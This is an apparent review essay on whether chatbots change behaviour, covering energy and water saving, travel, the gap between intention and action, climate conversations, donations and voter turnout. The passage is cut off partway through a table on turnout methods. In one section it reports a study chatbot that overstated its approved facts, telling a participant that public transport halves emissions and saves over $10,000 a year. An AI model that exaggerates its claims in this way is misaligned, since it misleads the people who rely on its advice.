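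The best-known programme is the home energy report, a letter that compares a household's consumption with that of similar neighbours. In 2011, the economist Hunt Allcott found that these letters reduced electricity use by about 2% on average in experiments with some 600,000 American households. In 2014, Allcott and the behavioural scientist Todd Rogers reported that when the letters stopped after two years, the savings shrank by only 10–20% a year. No study has followed a chatbot's users for nearly as long as this research followed households.

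Households can save more electricity when feedback shows how much each appliance uses. In *Disaggregate Consumption Feedback*, Gerster, Andor and Götte (2026) gave some households with smart meters this breakdown, and they used 5% less electricity than households that saw only their total. This may help to explain the result in Beijing, where about 16% of the content of the personalised messages was about appliances, compared with 4% in the ordinary reports. If most of the saving comes from knowing which appliance to turn off, a utility could provide that information in a simple chart.

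Other field evidence suggests that electricity is not always easier to save than hot water. In *Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation*, Goette and Lim (2025) studied more than 2,000 residents, using real-time feedback and comparisons with other people. Both shower programmes reduced shower use, but the air-conditioning programme had no effect on air-conditioning use. Cool rooms and hot showers are both comforts, so what people have to give up may matter more than which resource they are saving. Timing may also matter, because someone who sees their water use during a shower can turn the water off, while a weekly chatbot message arrives after the water has been used.

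Savings in one area don't necessarily spread to others. Goette and Lim found no spillover from their water-saving programmes. In *Beyond Single-Resource Nudges*, Bonan, d'Adda and colleagues cite a study in which feedback on water use reduced water consumption but increased electricity use, an effect that a trial measuring only water would miss. One explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done one good thing feel free to make less effort elsewhere.

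People's attention is also limited. Bonan et al. (2024) tested a water report with comparisons and tips on customers of a large Italian utility. It worked mainly for customers who weren't already receiving similar reports about gas or electricity. A chatbot that sends another weekly message may therefore add little for households that already get such reports, but it could replace several reports with one conversation. Bonan and colleagues have designed a trial of a similar idea without a chatbot, in which some of 190,638 customers receive a combined report in addition to their separate ones, but they haven't yet published results.

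Utilities can run large trials because they already have meter readings and a way to message customers. For example, Garg, Ko and colleagues ran an experiment with 45,000 customers in Hanoi through a utility's smart-meter app (*Scaling Low-Cost Digital Interventions*, 2025). A utility could test a chatbot by giving it to some customers and giving others a breakdown of their use by appliance, with standard tips. With tens of thousands of homes, researchers could detect a difference in use of one or two per cent without asking anyone to type in readings.

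### The chatbot's own water and energy use

Language models run in data centres, which use electricity for computing and often water for cooling. A chatbot that encourages conservation is worthwhile only if it leads people to save more energy and water than it uses.

Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. Longer exchanges use more. Sustainable Brands' *Practical Changes Could Reduce AI Resource Use Up to 90%* describes an experiment in which 1,000 exchanges with 400-word prompts and 400-word replies used 1.03 kWh, about 1 watt-hour each.

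If a household uses 10 kWh of electricity a day and a chatbot helps it save 2%, about as much as a home energy report does, it saves 200 watt-hours a day. At the higher figure, the replies to ten long messages a day use 10 watt-hours, which leaves a net saving of 190 watt-hours. The household would have to exchange 200 long messages with the chatbot every day to cancel out the saving.

The Beijing chatbot probably used more electricity per message than this, because OpenAI's o1 models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues counted an average of 46 conversations per participant, on top of the five weekly messages. If each of these used 10 watt-hours, ten times the higher figure, the total would be about 0.5 kWh per participant. A saving of 0.56 kWh a day for 35 days comes to about 20 kWh, or 40 times as much. If the true effect was only 4%, at the bottom of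 the plausible range, the chatbot would still have saved about 4 kWh per participant.

A saving of 3.6 litres of water a day would come to 126 litres over the five weeks. This saving is much less certain than the one for electricity, because the difference in hot-water use could be due to chance. But even if the advice had no effect on showers, the chatbot would have wasted little water. At ten times Google's figure per prompt, the same messages and conversations would use less than a fifth of a litre, about as much as a shower uses in a second.

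These calculations don't count all the resources a chatbot uses. Google's figure, for example, excludes the energy used to train the model, though that energy is shared across many users. A chatbot also uses resources without saving any if nobody acts on its messages. But for a chatbot that sends a few messages a week, how much it changes people's behaviour matters far more than the resources it uses.

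Cost may be a bigger obstacle. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kWh, saving 20 kWh in five weeks is worth $2, or 40 cents for each weekly message. In Beijing, a researcher read every piece of personalised advice before it went out, and a few minutes of their time could cost more than that. Cheaper checks would help, and so would savings that continued after the messages stopped, but the only evidence that the students' savings continued comes from their own reports.

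## Do chatbots change how people travel?

Giving up driving takes more effort than switching off a lamp on the way out, which students in Beijing could do to save electricity. A commuter has to find out where the bus stops, leave home at a different time and keep doing so each day. Researchers have tested several chatbots that encourage greener travel, but they measured what people believed, intended or remembered doing. Trials that gave people such a chatbot and recorded their trips are hard to find. Researchers have recorded travel in tests of e-mails, letters and charges, and the results suggest that messages alone change it very little.

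### Habit, cost and missing buses

Commuting is a strong default and very habitual, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy. Drivers don't compare the car with the bus every morning, so they may accept a good argument for the bus and still not think of it when they leave for work. Cars are also private, convenient and flexible, while public transport is often poor.

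People also seem to mind time on a bus more than time in a car. Hintermann, Schoeman and colleagues (2026), in *Pigovian Transport Pricing in Practice*, tracked the trips of Swiss people who drove at least two days a week. From their choices, the study estimated that they would pay 10 Swiss francs (about $10) to save an hour of driving, but 37 to save an hour on public transport, 32 for cycling and 43 for walking. By these estimates, half an hour on a bus is as burdensome as nearly two hours of driving. Regular drivers may dislike buses more than other people do, but they are the people a transport agency wants to reach.

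A chatbot can save someone the trouble of finding a route, but it can't add buses, make them faster or build a cycle path. If no bus goes near a person's workplace, the chatbot has nothing useful to suggest.

In *On Attitudes, Norms, Control Beliefs and Interfaces*, 168 people rated 38 imagined ways of commuting, each highlighting one feature of public transport, cycling or shared self-driving vehicles. Practical advantages and a sense of control made them more willing to switch than appeals to feeling did, and ecological appeals were less persuasive. Where public transport has a good timetable, a chatbot would probably persuade more people by talking about that than about the climate.

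Lower prices can help too. In Copenhagen, people who received a free month of public transport reported using it more, both during the month and five months later. Perhaps the offer got them to try a route they would otherwise have ignored.

### What messages did to recorded travel

*What we can learn from five naturalistic field experiments* (Kristal and Whillans, 2019) describes attempts to get employees of a large organisation to stop driving to work alone. The five experiments involved 68,915 people. Letters and e-mails promoting carpooling didn't get more employees to sign up for it or use it. Non-cash rewards and personalised travel plans had no positive effect either.

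Those plans are the closest comparison for the chatbot that found Marta the 7.40 express. Unlike a fixed plan, a chatbot can respond when someone objects that the bus takes too long, so it might work better, but that is only a hope. Many other unsuccessful nudges may also have gone unreported, according to an editorial in the same journal quoted by Emma Young of the British Psychological Society.

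Gessner, Habla and Wagner (2024), in *Can social comparisons and moral appeals encourage low-emission transport use?*, had slightly more success. They studied 341 employees of a German company who had accepted an annual travel budget instead of the right to a company car. Their expense claims showed which kinds of transport they had paid for. Each employee received four e-mails over eight weeks in late 2021. One version of the e-mails contained only general information about the budget, a second compared the employee's share of spending on public transport with that of colleagues, and a third added a moral appeal to use low-emission transport to combat climate change.

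The comparison alone had no reliable effect. With the moral appeal, the share of employees who claimed for a taxi, shared car or rental car in a given month fell by almost 10 percentage points, and the share who claimed for bikes or e-scooters rose by about as much. Public transport use didn't clearly change, nor did the amount employees spent on any kind of transport. The effect disappeared in the second half of the eight weeks. Expense claims also leave out trips in private cars, which many of these employees could use, so some may have driven themselves instead.

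The Swiss trial is more informative because a phone app recorded trips by every kind of transport. Hintermann and colleagues tracked 3,616 people for eight weeks. After four weeks, a randomly chosen third received information about the costs their travel imposed on others through pollution, accidents and congestion. Another third received the same information and also paid these costs out of a budget the researchers gave them. The rest were the control group.

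Charging people raised their cost of travel by about 19% and, over a month, cut the costs they imposed on others by 4.6%, mainly because they drove less and used other transport more. Information alone seemed to cut those costs by about 2%, but the result wasn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4.5% to a slight rise, so the trial doesn't prove that information is useless. Participants who scored above the median on a questionnaire about altruism did respond to information, so a chatbot might have some effect on people like them. But even the charge had a small effect, so there is little reason to expect much from a chatbot's messages.

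### Who would use a travel chatbot?

Gilang Majid, Iis Tussyadiah and colleagues at the University of Surrey have published a series of studies about a chatbot for visitors to the Gili Islands in Indonesia. The islands ban cars and motorbikes, so tourists mostly walk or cycle. The researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot could help tourists travel in a similar way at home. They first used interviews, focus groups and field observations to work out what such a chatbot should do, as the University of Surrey's *How can chatbots extend tourists' sustainable travel practices?* (2024) explains.

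They then developed a scale, a set of questions that together measure something nobody can observe directly. It covers seven factors that might predict whether people intend to use the chatbot and three that might predict whether they intend to adopt the greener behaviour.

The University of Surrey's *Can chatbots promote pro-environmental behaviour spillover among tourists?* (2024) found that people were most willing to use the chatbot if they expected it to be useful and to send messages at the right time. Credibility and control over privacy also mattered, but ease of use wasn't a key predictor. Personalisation made people less willing to use the chatbot, which contradicts earlier research.

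One possible reason is that people thought about the data a personalised chatbot would need. Marta's chatbot could recommend the right bus only because she had let the agency see her parking and travel-card records, which many commuters would refuse to do. In Beijing, personalised advice helped students save electricity, but those students had already volunteered to share their readings. Personalisation may help people who accept it but put others off, so an agency might start with general advice and let users decide whether to share more data.

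The most important predictors of whether people intended to use greener transport were how efficient they thought it was and whether the government supported it. Even people with access to greener transport hesitated to use it if they thought it was inefficient or the government offered too few incentives. People who were keener on the chatbot were also more inclined to travel sustainably, but this doesn't show that the chatbot would change how anyone travels, because someone who cares about the environment may like both.

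Both outcomes are also intentions. A tourist may enjoy the chatbot's messages and want to use it, but still keep driving. *Examining Digital Nudges to Influence Pro-Environmental Behavior* found only a weak link between intention and behaviour among 320 tourists.

### Reminding tourists of a green holiday

The Surrey team's next study came closer to measuring behaviour. A chatbot sent weekly messages for six weeks to Indonesian tourists who had visited the Gili Islands, asking them to recall environmentally friendly things they had done there, such as cycling instead of driving. The researchers call this "flashback nudging". A comparison group of people who had never visited the islands received educational messages instead.

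The tourists who received reminders reported using more sustainable transport at home than the comparison group, and the gap grew until the final week, according to the University of Surrey's *From beach break to behaviour change* (2025). These tourists also felt less guilty and more confident in their environmental values. The reminders seemed to make people's behaviour depend more on their environmental self-identity, which is how far they see themselves as someone who acts in environmentally friendly ways.

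The two groups differed in more than the reminders. Only one had been to the islands, and people who choose that kind of holiday may already travel differently at home. But a permanent difference should have appeared in the first week, so the growing gap is some evidence that the messages mattered. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and after being asked every week about green things they had done, they may have learned which answers the researchers hoped for. The team could have avoided most of these problems by recruiting only people who had visited the islands and sending the reminders to a random half of them.

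Tussyadiah's explanation is that "it's memory, not motivation, that holds the key". But the islands don't allow cars, so the visitors had to do without them. The reminder may have shown them that they could manage without a car, but at home they would still need a safe road to cycle on or a bus to catch.

The result for guilt is unusual because environmental messages often try to make people feel guilty, whereas these reduced guilt. Feeling better about themselves may have encouraged people to continue, but it could also lead to moral licensing, where people feel they have already done enough. The university announced the study as AI "turning tourists green for good", but six weeks of self-reports can't establish a lasting change in behaviour.

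### Changing beliefs about the bus

Researchers were testing persuasive travel chatbots before language models made them easy to build. In *Promoting Sustainable Mobility Beliefs with Persuasive and Anthropomorphic Design*, Diederich, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 225 participants and four versions of a chatbot. The versions differed in whether they used persuasive techniques and whether they seemed human, so the researchers could test each feature separately and see whether one strengthened the other. The persuasive techniques influenced participants' environmental beliefs, and making the chatbot more human-like could add to its persuasiveness. But changing these beliefs may not change how people travel, since many people who believe that buses are cleaner than cars still drive.

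*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that found a similar gap. It used five arguments for public transport and five for recycling, each with a supporting fact. Each of the 43 participants encountered the arguments for one topic in an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Because the content was the same in all three formats, any difference between the groups should have come from the format.

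| Participants who reported an increase in | Essay | Chatbot | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important the topic was to them | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Belief that the action is effective | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Intention to act | 29% | 29% | 21% |

The chatbot made the topic feel more important, and this was the only statistically significant difference. Its users were no more likely than essay readers to say they intended to do more. The next day, they answered an average of 2.9 out of 5 factual questions correctly, compared with 2.6 for game players and 2.1 for essay readers, but these differences could be due to chance.

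The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions. Only six people discussed public transport with the chatbot, and most participants already recycled often or used public transport regularly, which left little room for improvement. Participants also judged for themselves whether their views had changed, so the researchers measured only whether people felt persuaded.

The chatbot exaggerated even when it was given approved facts. Its instructions said that switching to public transport can cut a person's transport emissions by "up to 50%", but in one conversation it said that public transport cuts them by 50%. It also told the participant that the average commuter saves over $10,000 a year, and the participant began planning to buy a laptop and a phone. Saving that much would normally require giving up a car altogether, but the approved fact did not include that condition.

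How a chatbot phrases its advice can also matter. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, had 158 people imagine everyday decisions and tell a chatbot what they planned to do. A blunt chatbot told them what they should and shouldn't do, while a polite one suggested, for example, that they might consider public transport or cycling. The blunt advice provoked more reactance, the urge to resist when a freedom seems under threat, and left people less willing to change. But participants found the polite chatbot dull, which is a problem for a transport agency that needs commuters to keep reading its messages for months.

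### Counting car trips

*Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 282 users of an American start-up's AI trip planner. It compared an enthusiastic chatbot, a deliberately neutral one, and one with no instructions about tone. Users wrote longer messages to the enthusiastic version than to the other two. Users of the enthusiastic and neutral versions bought more subscriptions than users of the version without tone instructions. Both outcomes matter to the company, but neither shows whether anyone changed how they travelled, for example by taking a train instead of a plane.

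A transport agency would need many more people. Hintermann and colleagues had more than 1,100 people in each group of their Swiss trial, but judging by the uncertainty in their estimates, a trial of that size can reliably detect only changes of about 4% or more. Detecting a 2% change would require roughly 4,000 people in each group. Recruiting them would be hard, since Hintermann and colleagues had to invite 91,300 people to get 3,616. The agency would also have to pay for a control group, because Hintermann and colleagues overestimated the effect of the charge when they left theirs out of the calculation.

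Travel-card records would be cheaper, because the agency already has them. They would show whether Marta caught the bus on Tuesday, but not whether she would otherwise have driven, walked or worked from home. They also wouldn't show a change like the one in Germany, where employees used fewer taxis and hired cars without clearly using more public transport. An agency that wants fewer cars on the road has to count car trips, and for commuters like Marta it could start with their parking accounts.

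## Does agreeing with a chatbot lead to action?

Measuring behaviour, for example by counting car trips, is slow and expensive, so most researchers ask people what they intend to do instead. Psychologists have tested for decades whether intentions lead to action, often in studies of exercise and diet. When an experiment strengthens people's intentions, their behaviour usually changes too, but by a good deal less.

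### From intention to behaviour

Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) gives the best-known estimate of the gap between intention and action. They collected 47 randomised experiments that had clearly strengthened one group's intentions, then looked at what people did afterwards.

The experiments used many scales. To combine their results, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary, to get a number called *d*. Conner and Norman's *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (2025) gives Webb and Sheeran's averages as 0.66 for intentions and 0.36 for behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.66 means that the average person in the treated group has a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group. A *d* of 0.36 means that the average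 treated person does more of the behaviour than about 64% of the control group. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

In these experiments, behaviour changed about half as much as intentions. Later reviews found ratios both below and above that. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15, a third as much. In 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, intentions rose by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41, nearly two-thirds as much.

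Half may be too high an estimate for a chatbot that wins agreement and offers nothing more. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that had hardly changed intentions (0.07), and behaviour in those still rose by 0.20. Something else in the programmes must have contributed, such as practical help or greater confidence. There is also a bias in the other direction, because reviewers who keep only experiments with a clear effect on intentions tend to pick those in which chance exaggerated that effect. This makes the gap between intentions and behaviour look wider than it is.

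Some intentions also predict behaviour much better than others. Conner and Norman describe a study in which intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among people whose intentions wavered. Intentions tend to predict behaviour less well when the goal is hard or competes with other goals, and when people live in poorer circumstances. For example, a tenant may want a heat pump but have no right to install one.

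They also found that whether people expect to enjoy an activity predicts later changes in their behaviour better than whether they think it is good for them. Experiments that improved people's attitudes changed behaviour more when the goal was to do more of something than when it was to do less. Much environmental advice is about doing less of something, such as driving or using hot water. A chatbot may therefore have more success asking Marta to catch the 7.40 express on Tuesdays than asking her to cut down on driving, even though both requests amount to the same change.

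### Three experiments on climate conversations

Three experiments have tested whether talking to a language model strengthens green intentions, and their results conflict. In *OceanChat* (Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes, 2025), participants talked to animated sea animals. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), participants used an ordinary text chatbot. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Miriam Remshard and colleagues), participants could ask a chatbot which climate actions matter most.

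| Experiment | People analysed | Conversation | Compared with | Difference in intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 683 to 782 | Three rounds with a talking sea animal | A short scientific text and a picture | +0.17 on a five-point scale |
| Doudkin and colleagues | 1,129 | Five rounds with a text chatbot | A persuasive text | Close to zero |
| Remshard and colleagues | 1,201 | At least five messages to a chatbot | A web search | +0.20 on a five-point scale |

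In *OceanChat*, an animated beluga whale, jellyfish or seahorse told a short story about its life and how plastic or climate change was harming it. It then talked aloud with the participant and ended with an appeal to protect the sea. The researchers recruited 900 people. One group talked with the animal, a second read a similar first-person story next to the animated animal but couldn't talk to it, and a third read the scientific text.

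People who had talked to an animal were more willing than readers of the scientific text to choose refillable products and cut down on single-use plastic. They also picked more sustainable products in a pretend shopping task. The story without a conversation made no clear difference to either outcome. Support for climate policies didn't change. Reported plastic use didn't change either, which is unsurprising because people were asked about it again only a few minutes later.

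The exact figures from *OceanChat* deserve little weight because the researchers adjusted them for how likeable, intelligent and lifelike people found the animal, and for how much they felt for it. People gave these ratings after the session, and several of the ratings depended on which version they had seen. Adjusting for something the conversation has changed can hide part of the conversation's effect or exaggerate it.

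Participants also described both intentions and obstacles to acting on them. One promised to skip the straw next time, while others told the animals that they couldn't afford the greener product, or that one person's actions make no difference while institutions stay the same.

Doudkin and colleagues' experiment was also about plastic and climate change. Some participants read a fixed text, some talked to a chatbot that argued its case throughout, and some talked to a chatbot that first asked about their age, hobbies and views on the climate. Within each group, the message took one of four approaches: asking people to picture their future selves, appealing to their morals, telling them what to do, or using whatever approach the model chose. Hardly any of these combinations affected the human participants. The personalised chatbot slightly strengthened intentions when it talked about people's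 future selves, and the ordinary one slightly improved answers to questions about sustainable consumption. With so many combinations and outcomes, these two small effects could easily be due to chance.

Remshard and colleagues recruited only Americans who were already alarmed about climate change. Such people often know less than they think about which actions help most. One group talked to a personalised chatbot, which had a list of actions sorted by how much carbon they save and each participant's answers to questions about their home, car and beliefs. A second group talked to the same model, GPT-4.1, without this information. A third searched the web, using a version of Google from which the researchers had removed the AI summaries, and a fourth did nothing.

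Everyone then ranked 14 actions by impact and said how likely they were to take each one. The table shows how many places people's rankings were from the true ranks, on average, and how strongly people intended to take the high-impact actions open to them.

| Group | Average error in ranking, in places | Intention to take high-impact actions, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised climate chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 |
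| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 |
| Nothing | 4.26 | 3.40 |

The personalised chatbot improved people's rankings by only a quarter of a place compared with doing nothing. Web search improved them by less than a tenth of a place, which could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's lead over web search could also be due to chance. When participants rated each action's effect as small, moderate or large, the groups didn't differ.

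The personalised chatbot clearly motivated people more than web search did. But the web searchers' intentions were slightly weaker than those of people who did nothing, which makes the chatbot's lead look bigger. Its lead over doing nothing was 0.16 points, just short of significance once the researchers allowed for making several comparisons. Its lead over the ordinary chatbot wasn't significant either. People who used the ordinary chatbot scored 3.43, hardly different from the 3.40 of those who did nothing, which gives little support to Remshard and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots may motivate people even without special instructions.

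As far as the researchers could tell, learning more about the actions didn't explain the stronger intentions. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in their petition experiments. In the first one, the chatbot versions that people said had taught them most also changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), but they got no more signatures than the others (−0.15).

Remshard and colleagues didn't measure behaviour, because installing a heat pump takes longer than a survey and a vegetarian diet takes months to observe. They would also have needed a much larger study. The personalised chatbot had an effect on intentions of *d* = 0.18 compared with doing nothing. If the effect on behaviour were half as large, a trial would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, and this one had about 300.

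### Why the results differ

One reason is that the studies compared their chatbots with different things. *OceanChat* used a dry scientific passage. Doudkin and colleagues used a text that already took the same persuasive approach as their chatbot, so the conversation had to improve on a decent argument. Argyle and colleagues made a similar comparison in their political experiments and got a similar result.

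The sea animals also moved and spoke, while Doudkin and colleagues' chatbot used only text. This fits the later experiment with the whale and the celebrities, in which spoken conversations with animated characters changed people's shopping choices but a text chatbot didn't.

The studies also differed in whom they recruited. Doudkin and colleagues' participants held a range of views on the climate, whereas everyone in Remshard and colleagues' study was already worried about it. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, and chatbots may likewise strengthen green intentions mostly among people who already care about the climate. Remshard and colleagues' participants also asked the questions themselves, over 11 exchanges on average, so they had time to steer the conversation towards what they wanted to know.

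Any of these differences could explain the results, and so could chance, because all the effects are small. Nobody has yet tested the differences one at a time. A useful experiment would give the same arguments to worried and unworried people, with some people in each group getting them from a talking character and the rest through plain text.

### Simulated people are too easy to persuade

Recruiting thousands of participants is expensive, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models can stand in for them. To test this, Doudkin and colleagues gave a language model the profile of an imaginary person, including a name, age, job, hobbies and opinion about climate change, and had it answer the survey and talk to the chatbot as that person would. They created 1,200 of these synthetic participants, and also made a simulated double of each human participant using that person's real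 characteristics.

On a scale from 0 to 1, pro-environmental intentions rose by about 0.01 among the humans, 0.11 among their doubles and nearly 0.2 among the imaginary people. The computer-generated participants' answers about how much single-use plastic they already used also shifted by roughly a fifth of the scale, which is more than anyone's habits could change during a survey. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the models gave the answers that sound most virtuous.

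The simulations also didn't reliably identify the right approach. If they had, they would still be useful, because researchers could scale down the exaggerated effects. For reported plastic use, the approaches that changed simulated people's answers the most tended to change real people's answers the least (a correlation of −0.97). That figure comes from only four approaches, and the human changes were tiny, so it doesn't prove that simulations rank approaches in reverse, but it gives researchers no reason to trust them.

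The team had used 15,000 simulated participants to decide which approaches to try on people. Based on the results, it took four approaches into the human trial and dropped others, including appeals to what other people do. The trial may have failed partly because the simulations were a poor guide to which messages would work on people.

When Doudkin and colleagues analysed the humans separately, they did not find that the personalised chatbot reduced intentions. It did reduce them in another analysis, but that one combined all three kinds of participant, and two-thirds of them were language models. Remshard and colleagues therefore misunderstand the experiment when they cite it as evidence that a personalised chatbot can backfire.

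Simulated users can still help test a chatbot before people use it. *OceanChat* had 100 of them talk to its sea animals, and the conversations exposed confusing transitions and technical terms that needed explaining. Simulated users can reveal such faults even if they are easier to persuade than real people, but that would make them unreliable for predicting how many people will give up plastic bottles.

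### How long agreement lasts

An intention can lead to action only if it lasts until the person has a chance to act on it. Two studies of climate sceptics give some idea of how quickly the effect of a conversation fades, although they measured beliefs rather than intentions.

Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked people for their main reservation about climate change. Of the 1,947 who had one, 15% thought that climate change has natural causes, 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem and 8% worried about the economic effects of climate policies. One group then discussed their reservation with a language model. A second group talked to the model about an unrelated topic, and a third also had an unrelated conversation but then read that scientists agree about climate change.

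The conversation about people's own reservations made them less sure of those reservations, while reading about the scientific consensus did not significantly change how sure they were. Both made people's general attitudes somewhat more favourable to climate action. Remshard and colleagues report that about 36% of the conversation's effect remained after a month. That is close to the share that lasted a month in the British political experiments.

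Matthew Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland had less success. They compared talking to ChatGPT with reading a press release about a climate science report. Scimex's notice about the research, *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, describes the effects as small and inconsistent. Remshard and colleagues report that the effects were gone after two weeks.

The difference may come from what the conversations were about. Czarnek and colleagues' model addressed the one objection each person had named, and people may remember a good answer to a specific objection better than a general case for believing climate scientists. The two teams also measured different things, so the figures of 36% and zero aren't strictly comparable.

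The fading matters less when someone can act during the conversation, such as by signing up for a green tariff, than when they have to stay persuaded while waiting for three quotes from heat pump installers. This is consistent with the finding about stable intentions, since an intention that has mostly faded by the time the quotes arrive won't predict much.

### Acts that cost something

People can agree with a chatbot, or tell a researcher they intend to use less plastic, without changing what they do. Donating money is a better test of whether a chatbot leads people to act, and researchers were using it before today's language models existed. In 2020, Weiyan Shi and colleagues had 790 people talk to a chatbot that asked them to donate to charity. They varied whether the chatbot presented itself as a person or a machine, and what it asked people before making its appeal. Those who believed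 they were talking to a person were more likely to donate. But the experiment had no control group, so it couldn't show whether the chatbot raised any extra money.

Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments included a control group. The first experiment tested several actions that made different demands on participants, who could sign the petition, give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and raise money for the organisation behind the petition through the dull task of clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click.

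Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points, but donations rose by only 4.9% of the bonus, or about 8p a person, and participants made an average of just 2.3 more clicks. The effect on clicking depended heavily on one petition, about child poverty, and was no longer significant without it. Persuasion may weaken as acts demand more of people, but the researchers had told the models to get signatures, not money or clicks, which could also explain the weaker effects on donations and clicking.

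Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI against skilled human persuaders, and in one experiment the chatbot asked for money directly. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising company that had worked for Save the Children for seven years, and asked them to raise money for the charity. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers instructed it to explain, with concrete facts, what a donation would achieve.

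Of the experiment's 2,888 participants, 1,528 typed messages to the model and 1,019 to a canvasser. The other 341, the control group, messaged a chatbot about a topic unrelated to politics or charity. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The conversations with the model and the canvassers typically lasted ten minutes. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

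People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more, on average, than the control group. Those who had talked to the model gave 21.3p more, over three times the canvassers' effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the model and the canvassers is 11p to 18p, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The model raised the share of people who gave something by 6 percentage points, but most of its advantage came from donors giving a larger part of their pound.

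This is much stronger evidence than a rise on an intention scale, because the money was real and participants could have kept it. The effect is also larger than the 8p in the petition experiment, probably in part because the model was asking for the right thing. A newer model and a well-known children's charity may also have helped.

The canvassers were at a disadvantage, however, because they normally talk to people and here they had to type, without pasting in prepared answers. In the experiments on opinions, the model lost its lead over champion debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. The researchers didn't repeat that test with donations, so they can't say how much of the model's success came from speed. The model also had a strategy that earlier research had shown to work, while the canvassers presumably relied on what works for them in person. The experiment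 shows that a model can beat professional fundraisers in a text chat, which is where a charity would use a chatbot anyway, but not that it would beat them on a doorstep.

The sums were also much smaller than those in ordinary fundraising. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23 and brought in less than 7p extra. In its seven years of work for Save the Children, AppcoUK raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of £36.50 each. Those donors gave their own money, and nobody had paid them to listen.

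### One donation and a lasting habit

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is about the easiest costly act a researcher could ask for. Participants had only just received the money, could give it away straight after the conversation, and had to decide only once. Marta has to get up earlier on Tuesday, wait for a bus in the rain and do it again the week after. By then the conversation is no longer recent, and she still has the option of driving.

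Four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate, and could no longer detect an effect of either the model or the canvassers. People who had talked to the model gave 1.4p more than people who had talked to a canvasser, with a confidence interval from 2.2p less to 5p more. The original difference was 14.7p, so at least two-thirds of it had probably gone. The model had persuaded people to donate the first time, but it doesn't seem to have made them more generous later.

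One conversation may not be enough to change what people do. A habit forms when people repeat an act in the same situation until they no longer have to decide to do it, and a chatbot that wrote every week could prompt them to repeat it. In the Beijing dormitories, the electricity savings lasted while the messages kept coming. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations remain effective or build on one another.

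A chatbot can also ask for a single act with lasting effects, which doesn't require a new habit. Someone who insulates the loft uses less gas every winter. A monthly donation continues until the donor cancels it, so the inertia that keeps Marta driving would help the charity. These acts cost far more than £1, though, and the petition experiment's modest effects on giving and clicking are a reason not to expect too much. Hackenburg and colleagues list large and recurring donations among the outcomes that researchers have yet to test.

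Voting falls somewhere in between. It is a single act, but it takes some effort and usually happens days or weeks after the conversation. Voter rolls record who voted.

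## Can a chatbot raise voter turnout?

The best evidence that a chatbot can get people to vote is still an experiment on Resistbot, a scripted bot whose reminder raised turnout among its own users by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Nobody seems to have published a trial that uses voter rolls to test a chatbot built on a language model, so we have to judge what one might achieve from surveys and from studies of older ways of reaching voters.

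### How researchers count voters

Researchers can test whether a message raises turnout by sending it to a random half of a list of people, then checking voter rolls after the election to see who on the list voted. They match people to the rolls by name, birth date and address, which sometimes fails. Matching should fail about equally often in both halves, so the failures tend to make a real effect look smaller but shouldn't create a false one.

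Surveys are cheaper, but some people say they voted when they didn't, because they think they should have. A chatbot can make this worse, because someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing why voting matters may be more embarrassed to admit they stayed at home. The survey would then show a rise in turnout even if no more people had voted.

Even with voter rolls, small effects are hard to detect. If about half the people on the list normally vote, a trial needs roughly 12,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise of 1.8 percentage points. It needs more than 600,000 in each group to detect a rise of 0.25 points. Data on who voted in the past can reduce these numbers, but not to the few hundred people that most chatbot experiments recruit.

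### What worked before chatbots

Political scientists have run hundreds of turnout experiments, and most have concluded that personal contact works best. *Nonprofit Messaging and the 2020 Election* (LeRoux, Langer and Plotner, 2022) reviews research in which home visits and conversational phone calls raised turnout more than letters and scripted calls did. In one of these experiments, how callers delivered the message mattered far more than what it was about.

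The size of the effect also depends on how much attention the election gets. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalysed 240 American experiments. They counted presidential and midterm elections as high-interest and all others, such as local elections and run-offs, as low-interest. The table shows some of their averages.

| Method | Whose turnout the figure describes | Low-interest elections, in points | High-interest elections, in points |
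|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to people's homes | People who talked to the canvasser | +4.58 | +3.05 |
| Phone calls by volunteers | People who talked to the caller | +3.62 | +2.28 |
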